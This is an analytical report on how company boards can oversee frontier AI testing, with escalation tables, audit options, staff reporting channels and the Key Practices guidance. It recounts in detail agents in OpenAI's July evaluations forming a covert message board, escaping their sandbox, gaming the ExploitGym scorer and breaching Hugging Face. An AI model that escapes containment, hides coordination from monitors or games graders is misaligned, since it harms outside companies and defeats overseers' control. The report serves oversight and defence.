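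The safety committee may have had no staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them, although it had hired staff to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The foundation doesn't have to accept that division. Under the California agreement, the company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides any dispute over what is reasonable. So if the committee has no staff, it probably hasn't insisted on having any.

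The committee is stronger on expertise. Besides Kolter, the members OpenAI announced in September 2024 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency. This made the committee unusually well qualified to question tests of a model's hacking ability.

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring. Some of its criticism rests on what OpenAI has not published, though outsiders cannot tell from a committee's silence whether it is active. One of its findings is easy to check in public documents. OpenAI has two sets of safety rules. The older, the Preparedness Framework, covers models that only the company's staff use, but in early September it still did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The newer, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, largely covers models that OpenAI has released, and breaching it can bring penalties under California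 law. For a model still being tested, the committee therefore has to rely mostly on the Preparedness Framework, which carries no such penalty.

### Anthropic's committee, trust and founders

The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, do not work for the company. Anthropic's seven founders cast their 50.1% of the vote through a company called Founder LLC. A majority of the seven directs it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders are enough to decide how it votes. But neither the founders nor the chief executive can remove a director appointed by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In this respect Anthropic's directors are more independent than OpenAI's.

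Management is nonetheless close to the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, also chairs the board. She is also on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires independent directors in that role, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. That power was designed to restrain management, but it also allows an executive to help nominate directors.

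The trust's position may also be less secure than it looks. The newsletter thezvi, which went through the filing closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote. The same newsletter considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust is meant to have five members with expertise in fields that include AI safety and national security, and a specialist in global health chairs it.

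Under Delaware law a full board can order its company to stop almost anything, so Anthropic's seven directors could halt a test. The other five could outvote the two on the safety committee. KSL and NDTV Profit, in their accounts of the filing, explain who elects whom but don't mention any power for the committee to stop work by itself. If it has none, its members would need two more votes on the board. OpenAI's committee can stop at least a release without the agreement of the other directors.

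Anthropic's published rules have also come to depend more on judgement. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, and Semafor reported that the February 2026 rewrite dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. That is reasonable, but the old pledge gave directors who wanted to stop something to point to. Without it, they have to win the argument on its merits against colleagues who know what a pause would cost.

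The policy also commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports, with some redactions, and to seeking outside review of them. GovAI values the reports' transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A committee that read only these reports would know only what management had chosen to include. As for competence, Narasimhan is a physician whose company must regularly decide whether a drug trial is too dangerous to continue, and Liddell was once Microsoft's chief financial officer. Both backgrounds are relevant, but neither man is a specialist in AI or computer security, and Narasimhan has a very large company to run.

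### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

At the other three companies, the design of a committee matters less than who holds the shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly three-fifths at Meta, where he is both chairman and chief executive. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in 2026 in an offering that concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk. A director who halted a test against Zuckerberg's or Musk's wishes could expect to lose their seat. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by contrast, doesn't control the votes, so directors with the founders' support could overrule him.

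Alphabet and Meta have assigned oversight of major risks to their audit committees, according to their annual filings up to 2025. These committees also oversee the accounts, legal compliance and data security, so they have to divide their attention between these and safety testing. Meta's experience shows how little ordinary shareholders can do when a board is slow to act on a risk. The company resisted for years when shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

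A regulator can make directors more independent even in a company that one person controls. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook (now Meta). The settlement required a privacy committee whose members Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, could not appoint or dismiss alone. These three companies have all promised a safety committee, but nobody has yet required them to have one.

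### The White House Accord

They made that promise on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed what the White House calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main provisions, which commit each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

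- Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

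The reporting line is the best part for directors, because management can't soften the auditors' findings if the committee hears them directly. The provision on the committee is weaker in other respects. It requires independence without defining it, so a company might count a director with close business ties to the chief executive as independent. It doesn't require expertise or expressly give the committee power to stop a test or a release. The duty to ensure repairs arguably implies such a power, since a committee can hardly ensure that staff repair a testing environment if it can't close the environment until they do, though a controlling founder's lawyers might dispute that reading.

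A smaller flaw in the second layer is that the same team checks the controls and is responsible for repairing them. Auditors usually stay out of repairs because they would later have to audit their own work.

The accord is voluntary and fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It establishes no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. It may still have some legal effect, since Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* reports an argument that the FTC could act against a company that breaks a public promise. Such a case would be simplest against a company that never set up a committee, and much harder against one whose committee met twice a year and asked no questions. The signatories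 wrote that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

### Escalation thresholds

A board's right to information is of little use if nobody knows when to use it. The people who first notice a problem are usually running the test, have a deadline, and may lose their results if they stop. An escalation threshold is a rule, set in advance, about which events must be reported to which level of the company and how fast, so the people running the test don't have to decide whether to report a problem. One example is Boeing's rule that directors should hear of significant safety events within 24 hours.

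The following table is an illustration and doesn't come from any developer. It covers one kind of event, an agent found outside its permitted network.

| Level | What staff have found | Who must hear, and how fast | What happens to the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tried to leave and the barrier held | Security team, the same day; the safety committee sees monthly totals | It continues |
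| 2 | The agent reached another system inside the company | Head of security, within 4 hours; committee chair, within a week | That run stops |
| 3 | The agent reached the internet, or used a password nobody had given it | Chief executive and committee chair, within 12 hours | All tests in that environment stop until someone outside the testing team has checked it |
| 4 | The agent entered an outsider's system, or staff can't rule this out | Chief executive and committee chair, within 2 hours; the whole committee, within 24 hours | All tests of that kind stop until the committee agrees to a restart |

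Suppose an engineer reads the logs at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday and sees that an agent has connected to an internal server it had no permission to use. This is a level 2 event, so the head of security must know by 6 p.m. At 5 p.m. the engineer finds that the agent went through the server to the internet. The event is now at level 3, so the environment closes and the committee chair must know by 5 a.m. on Wednesday. At 9 p.m. the security team finds signs of a login at another company and can't tell whether it succeeded. The event is now at level 4, so the chair must get a call by 11 p.m. and the whole committee must know by 9 p.m. on Wednesday. These deadlines apply even though nobody has yet established that any harm occurred.

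Two further rules would make the table harder to evade. The time limit would start when someone first suspects an event, because confirming it can take days. Anyone could raise the level, but only someone outside the testing team could lower it.

Such a rule might have changed events at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, models in training had gained unauthorised access to the internet about two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which would be level 3 in the table. A team also noticed in May that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the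 attack began. Under the table's rules, Kolter would have heard in May, and the responders in June could not have chosen to let the tests continue.

This comparison makes the table look better than it is, because a table written after an event will always cover that event. The comparison still suggests that thresholds should depend on things an engineer can observe, such as where a connection went. The team in May saw the messages but misjudged their importance, and a rule telling staff to report "significant" events would have failed for the same reason.

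Too many alarms would also be a problem, since a chair who gets a call every night will stop answering. The number of alarms at the highest level looks manageable, as Anthropic found six intrusions in more than 141,000 runs. Nobody has published a comparable count for level 3, and a company would have to set that threshold by trial and error.

### Internal audit

Incidents can be escalated to a board only if someone detects them. Anthropic's models first entered outside systems in April, but the company did not discover this until July. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it normally uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the July attack. A board therefore needs someone to check that monitoring is running before an incident occurs.

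In most large companies, that person works in internal audit, a team that tests whether the company's controls work and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the choices a developer would face. The head of the team proposes a yearly plan and the board approves it, so directors can put testing environments on the list themselves. An audit can examine different things:

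- The model, including whether the evaluations measure its real abilities. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it costs the most, can delay releases, and goes out of date quickly.
- The systems around the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and the response to incidents. These change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary computer security skills can do much of the work.
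- Governance, meaning who can approve a release, how warnings travel upwards and what the board does with them. This is the cheapest audit and stays valid the longest.

A board worried about containment needs a systems audit most. A governance audit could confirm that a company had a good escalation table and that staff knew about it, and still miss an open internet connection. The systems audit would have to include hands-on tests. Anthropic and its evaluation partner both believed that their test machines were offline, and an auditor who only read their documents would have believed it too. To find the mistake, the auditor would have had to try connecting to the internet from one of the machines.

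Companies can employ their own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Internal auditors keep sensitive information inside the company but depend on it for their careers. An outside firm is more independent but increases the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a senior employee leads the work and brings in specialists. They also want different things audited at different intervals. They cite an estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would miss two out of three releases. Escalation rules could be audited once a year.

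The hardest choice is probably how much access to give auditors. They need logs and details of the company's infrastructure to check containment, and these are among the company's most closely guarded secrets. The paper suggests giving auditors tiered access based on what each task requires.

All this is analysis of design options, not of actual audits. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers went beyond technical checks to examine the organisation itself. The accord's second layer, which resembles internal audit, may change this if the team reports to the directors rather than to the head of research.

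### Staff reporting channels

The people who run the tests are there every day, unlike auditors, who visit from time to time. Not For Private Gain quotes one OpenAI employee as saying of the Hugging Face attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A board would want to hear about those incidents from an employee before the attack.

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel through which employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can give such warnings anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the employee what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses, so executives can't lawfully keep a qualifying report from the board.

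A useful side effect of the statute is that Kolter's right to information at OpenAI no longer depends entirely on what management chooses to tell the board. He is entitled to whatever the company's directors regularly receive, which under the statute includes these reports.

However, the channel covers only breaches of the act itself and specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines strictly. An engineer who thinks a test machine is online may have neither to report. Contractors and the staff of outside evaluators run some of the riskiest tests, but they can't rely on the channel because they are not employees of the developer. A quarter is also a long time compared with the attack on Hugging Face, which took a weekend.

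Companies can go further voluntarily. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its current policy as similar to those in the previous one. Under the earlier policy, staff could anonymously report any breach to the executive in charge, and complaints about that executive went to members of the board. Running a test without the protections promised in the policy would count as a breach, however small the danger.

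### Who stopped the work in 2026

Both companies halted work in 2026, which gives some evidence of who makes the decision to stop.

Anthropic halted its hacking tests in July based on its own review of past runs, and it didn't say whether its directors took part in the decision. The company added in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

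OpenAI's first pause came in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI did so because of the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the critical level, the highest in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

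OpenAI's second pause, in late September, covered training, testing and other uses of its most capable models that involve tools. Press Trust of India, describing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to an agent that had reached an outside chatbot from a training run on 20 September. AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The cause matters for judging the decision, because OpenAI reacted within days if it was the September event but waited for weeks if it was the summer events.

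On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release, but the report attributed the decision to OpenAI as a whole. The committee may have required the decision, agreed to it or only been told about it.

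The public record of the directors' role in these events is thin. It includes Kolter's testimony, which came before the events, and OpenAI's statements that it briefed the committee and that the committee would oversee the Hugging Face investigation. In each case the evidence for stopping came from the company's own staff, and management appears to have acted on it. A committee that never has to order a stop may be doing its job well, because executives who expect the board to stop them will often stop first, but the record would look the same if nobody consulted the committee.

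The decision to restart would be a better guide than the decision to stop. Executives have good reasons to stop after a public embarrassment, and few people inside the company will object. After a few weeks, the pause is costing money, competitors are catching up, and the evidence that the repair worked comes from the people who want to resume. OpenAI's worst decision in this period was arguably to resume its tests on 7 July. If a committee could have only one power over testing, it would be better to have the power to refuse a restart than to order a stop. Refusing a restart is also easier, because a restart can usually wait for the directors to meet.

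### Do directors have the time and expertise?

Many people who run such tests would say that directors shouldn't make these decisions at all. Directors are part-time, and most have other jobs. The agents involved in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and no director could read more than a sample or would know what to look for. A board that meets quarterly will see about one major release between meetings. Directors who try to judge tests under these conditions may stop harmless ones because they sound alarming, or approve dangerous ones because a confident executive has explained them well. The committee's involvement may also make engineers feel less responsible for safety.

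Most of this is true, and it is a good argument against asking directors to judge tests, but the arrangements described above don't require them to. Directors decide beforehand which events stop the work, and engineers apply the rule. Auditors check whether the machines are sealed. The committee then decides whether the evidence is good enough to restart. It can ask who checked the repair, whether that person reports to the team that wants to resume, and what would have shown that the repair had failed. Drug companies already work in a similar way. During a large trial, a committee of outside experts monitors the results and advises whether to stop, and the company's directors don't read the patients' files.

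The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone on the committee has to recognise a bad answer. Teligent's directors had heard about their regulator's warning letters but seem not to have understood what they meant. One member with real knowledge of the field would help a great deal, as Kolter presumably does at OpenAI, and so would a few staff who work only for the committee. Both would cost little by these companies' standards. Directors' time is harder to find. Boeing's aerospace safety committee met about every six weeks, and the supplier's defects still got through. Models change faster than aircraft, so a developer's committee would probably need to meet at least as often, which would be a large commitment for a director who also runs Novartis.

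## The security of testing environments

Directors who approve a restart are judging whether the test machines will stop an agent that tries to get out. Engineers call this protection containment, and it is easy to confuse with other kinds.

### What containment means

Containment is the set of measures that keep an agent's actions and their effects inside its testing environment, even when the agent tries to get out. The most obvious measure is limiting which computers the agent can reach. Containment also includes monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent, because any limit may fail.

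Security teams usually defend against attackers who start outside the company and have no permission to enter. Securing a test environment is different because the agent starts inside, on a machine the company gave it and often with passwords the company issued. In a hacking test, its instructions are to find weaknesses.

Containment is also different from training the model to behave. Good training makes an agent less likely to try to leave the testing environment, and containment has to work when that training fails. Anthropic's models still had their safety training when they entered outside systems. A board that asks about containment may get a reassuring answer about something else, such as the company's information security certificate or a chart of the model's good behaviour.

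### Why a normal security audit can miss the problem

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each run in the company's research environment had its own isolated container, the agents in the July tests had no direct internet access, and software packages came from an internal service. The environment might well have passed a standard audit checklist, but nobody has published an audit of it.

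The agents could also use the package service in ways OpenAI had not planned. They shared a password to the service, and in May they used it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw. An auditor looking for unauthorized logins would have found nothing wrong, even though the agents were no longer working separately.

Later the agents exploited flaws in the service, including some its maker didn't know about. Audits mostly check whether a company has fixed publicly known flaws. Human attackers find unknown flaws too, but that takes time and skill, so companies tend to assume nobody will spend weeks on an obscure internal service. That assumption is unsafe when hundreds of agents are working continuously.

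Government bodies have begun to say that the usual incident-response methods don't fit AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report warns that a technically secure system can still cause harm through unintended actions, and that agents may fail faster than people can respond. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, assumes that incidents are inevitable and wants to judge AI systems partly on whether their operators can contain those incidents. It also warns that a company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than it needs to.

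An ordinary audit would still have helped OpenAI. Shared passwords are a familiar weakness, and on 19 July agents took over one of the company's machines through a flaw that was already public. A good audit result is a reasonable minimum for a testing environment, but it is weak evidence that the environment can withstand an attack by the system being tested.

### How the July tests reached Hugging Face

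The tests measured whether two models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards than it had in the tests. The other, a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, did most of the damage.

The ExploitGym paper says that some of its tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. It let some agents work on the tasks for much longer than its products allow, to find the limit of their ability. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The design of a test therefore affects containment, because an agent with an impossible task and plenty of time is more likely to look for a way out of the testing environment.

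By the end of May, agents could reach the internet without a direct connection and cooperate from separate containers, although OpenAI had assumed they could do neither.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and left a file there. Four days later an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking for it, and other agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and also saw forbidden internet access.

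On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but let the test continue. The agents kept using the service in these ways until it failed late on 4 July.

The failure brought in responders again, and this time they found accounts that agents had created for themselves. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared password from new work and blocked the routes they had found. Eight days earlier, the June responders had identified a message board that agents could use to communicate with each other, but the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about it during these repairs.

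Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and within a day they had set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the production units that process datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. They also used an account belonging to a customer of another company and an application run by a customer of the hosting company Modal.

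The best outside account of the agents' part in this is METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. AFP reported that nearly 700 of them took part in the attack.

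OpenAI noticed none of this while it was happening. It had no monitor reading the models' reasoning, so it depended on a security tool that watched the computers. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that employees struggled to keep up with the data.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July it disclosed an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent" and said it had told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

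At noon on 19 July OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of accounts on the package service. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as passwords it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

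An attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the Hugging Face breach, triggered the alert of 19 July. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the breach much later, and probably from Hugging Face.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defence for May, when the evidence was a few odd files, but a much weaker one for 27 June, because by then the responders had correctly described the problem and still left the test running. California's lawsuit alleges that the intrusion was foreseeable, which is a separate legal question.

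### The Key Practices of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies published advice on preventing a repeat, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The advice is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov explains, an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term.

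The document is not legal guidance, but National Law Review expects the ten practices in it to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. Boards therefore have a reason to compare their own company's practices with them now. Practices 1 to 7 cover the stages from preparation to restart, and practices 8 to 10 cover reporting.

Under Practice 1, which covers technical controls, developers should give agents only the access a task needs, use each machine only once where possible, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and restrict network access to approved destinations. They should expect agents to find mistakes often. Single-use machines would have mattered most at OpenAI, where notes survived because a shared service kept running after each run ended.

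Under the same practice, developers should also tell agents the limits of their task, which takes almost no effort. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much the instructions alone achieved. Even with a hundredfold reduction, a company running thousands of agents will see some attempts, so it still needs the barriers.

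To prepare people, Practice 2 calls for severity scores, drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and independent auditors and evaluators. It also contains the rule on accepting risk, which matters most to directors.

Practices 3 and 4 concern detection. Developers should define what each agent may do and monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They can place decoys that reveal when an agent goes outside its limits. They should also test their monitors by attacking them, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs. The passwords and keys that OpenAI's agents obtained on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

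TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticizes the NIST document for omitting accounts and access tokens from its list of things to monitor. A security vendor has an interest in finding gaps, but the July case supports the criticism, because the alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents was about unusual account use.

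Practices 5 and 6 cover the response to an incident. Developers should preserve the models, environments and logs that an investigation needs, and have people verify the key facts. They should shut down affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords the agents obtained. OpenAI relied on people to do this, which was slow. It reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but found another copy running on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

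Practice 7 covers recovery. Before restarting, developers should rebuild from clean copies, repair the flaws, and check that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. OpenAI rebuilt the package service before 7 July and blocked the routes it knew of, but its report mentions no test of whether agents could still communicate or get out of the environment. Agents did both within about a day.

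Under the practice, recovery from a training incident should also neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. This is easy to overlook because the model keeps what it has learned even if engineers rebuild the server in a day. OpenAI's research model had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board, and the company found that training had rewarded improvised communication. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents based on that model found a new way to leave notes.

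### Who accepts the risk

Under practice 2, a developer conducts a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, the developer starts or resumes the work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

The events at OpenAI in June and July show why the rule is useful. In its report, the company attributes the advice of 27 June to on-call staff and doesn't say who approved the restart of 7 July. An on-call engineer can judge whether a server is working, but someone responsible for the whole business should decide whether to accept a risk to other companies for the sake of a faster test.

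The board still has to settle three things under the rule. "Senior leadership" would ordinarily mean executives, so the directors should say which ones, and preferably include somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date. One assessment can cover many runs, which is sensible when a company starts hundreds of them, but an assessment written in April could not have taken the May notes into account. The board could make approval lapse whenever the model or the environment changes substantially, or when an agent gets out of the environment. It should also decide what evidence an executive needs before being "satisfied", since the word sets no standard.

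OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full argument about risk with evidence for each step, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI may not allow the same rigour.

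Even a rough safety case would give directors an argument to test. In one written before July, OpenAI might have argued that its agents had no direct internet access and therefore couldn't reach outsiders, so a test without safeguards would endanger nobody else. A director with no technical training could have asked what else the agents could reach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now isolates its research more strictly. Untrusted model code must run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. Technical controls block high-risk work from accessing the internet directly or indirectly. The company also removed the package service that the agents had used.

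OpenAI also expanded monitoring. Automated systems examine agents' actions and any available reasoning, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

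The pause rule is probably the most valuable of these changes because it would have required responders on 27 June, who had a correct alert, to justify continuing rather than stopping. Its effect depends heavily on what counts as a false alert. A tired responder might reason that a hacking test should produce suspicious activity, and close the case. The company would do well to define a false alert as one where the agent stayed inside its limits, whatever the purpose of the test.

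OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate already knowing the details of the attack. Reuters reports that OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about monitoring models' reasoning, since some early research suggests that a model's reasoning may not show that it plans to break a rule. This is a good reason to keep monitoring accounts, computers and networks as well.

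OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. It says that escalation will depend on severity, and that the triggers will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents.

### What the changes cost

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, though the figure varies between workloads. Inference compute is the computing a model needs to produce its output, as opposed to the computing used to train it.

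Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on computing for research, including $500 million on inference that needs monitoring. The monitors cost another $100 million, which adds 5% to the research computing budget. If the board approves no extra money or machines, the developer can do only five-sixths as much of the monitored work, and a programme of evaluations that used to take 30 days takes 36.

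Halts also cost money. If all the research machines in this example stood idle for two weeks, the company would waste about $77 million. On computing costs alone, monitoring would pay for itself if it prevented two such halts a year, but not if it prevented only one. OpenAI halted work twice in 2026. This comparison is crude because idle machines can often do other work and no monitor prevents every halt. It also leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and the harm to companies that agents break into, which a board should count even though it falls on others.

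The amount of work lost to the pause rule depends on how precisely staff can halt activity. If three alerts a week can't be cleared in time, and each stops all work for six hours, the developer loses 18 of the week's 168 hours, or about 11%. If each alert stops only one of twenty equal workloads, the loss is about 0.5%. Tools that let responders halt a single test or model are therefore worth paying for, and OpenAI says it is building them. Someone also has to answer alerts overnight, and keeping one person awake on each of three teams at all times takes about 13 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays.

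Delay may well be the biggest drawback of the new standards, and OpenAI has not published a figure for it. Help Net Security reported in August that the standards had significantly delayed frontier research and that many workloads were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded. Executives will notice the delay every week, but they won't see the incidents that the standards prevent. A board that approves the budget should therefore also require anyone to get its consent before switching off the monitoring to save time or computing power.

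Under the 30-minute targets, a concern can take half an hour to reach staff, and the work can continue for another half hour before it stops. On 11 July, 29 minutes passed between the upload that began the breach of Hugging Face's servers and the agents' sharing of live credentials from those servers on their message board. An alert at that stage would have come too late. The system can prevent harm only if it reacts to earlier signs inside the testing environment, or if software stops the agent without waiting for a person. OpenAI is working on automatic termination for cases where staff don't answer.

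### Questions a director can ask

As in an internal audit, directors should ask for the results of tests and drills rather than rely on written policies. The following questions come from the July failures and the Key Practices.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What can an agent under test reach, including through shared services? | A map of every connection, and the result of a recent attempt to get out by people who didn't build the environment |
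| Can one agent leave something for another to find? | A test in which staff leave a file during one run and look for it in the next |
| Which tests run without monitoring? | The share of last month's runs that the monitors covered, and a named executive for each exception |
| How quickly can staff stop a test? | Times from real alerts and from an unannounced drill at a weekend |
| Can staff find every running copy of a model? | A drill that measures the time until the last copy stops |
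| Who accepted the risk of this run? | A signed and dated assessment that states the remaining risk and when the approval lapses |
| How do we know the last repair worked? | A replay of the incident in the repaired environment |
| How often do agents try to leave and fail? | A monthly count for each model, with an explanation of any rise |

The last row covers attempts that did no harm, which managers may see no reason to report. CISA's *Shields Up*, which advises corporate leaders on ordinary cyberattacks, recommends lower thresholds for telling senior management during periods of heightened threat, and asks companies to report malicious activity to the agency even when their controls blocked it. The same reasoning applies well to AI agents, since one that failed to get out on 8 May was the first of many to try the same service. CISA also wants board members to take part in tests of response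 plans, and directors who have done so will more easily recognise an implausible answer about response times.

When a contractor runs the tests, the developer may hold none of this evidence, and the directors would have to ask whether the developer's contracts entitle it to see the results.

### Does isolation spoil the test?

Tight isolation conflicts with the realistic testing that the security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute favour. This is a serious objection, because an agent in an isolated environment may fail a task that it could complete with internet access, and the developer may then release a model that is more dangerous than the results suggest.

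Isolation can lead agents to try to escape. The agent that tried to escape on 8 May did so because its task required files from the internet, which it couldn't access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, and says it is hard to ensure that every problem in a large training run can be solved in the intended way. Developers can reduce this problem by checking beforehand that agents have the tools they need, and by dropping tasks that nobody has shown to be possible.

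Weak containment also made the July test a poor measurement. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit software flaws by themselves. According to Greenblatt, the agents developed a universal method of cheating on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it. A score from such a run is weak evidence of the ability the test was designed to measure. OpenAI did learn what its agents could do against the defences of a real company, Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

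Researchers can get most of the realism they want without an open internet connection. A developer can supply software packages in advance, copy the websites that a task needs, and build practice networks that resemble real ones. The Key Practices also allow necessary network access through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved destinations. If a test needs a live target, the developer can find a company that consents and has its own staff watch the test.

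The objection is strongest for tests of how a model behaves when nobody has told it to stay within limits. Clear instructions make escapes rarer, but they also hide the tendency these tests are meant to measure. Researchers therefore have a good reason to leave the instructions out, but if they do, the barriers around the agent have to be stronger than usual.

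## Exposure through vendors, outside evaluators and partners

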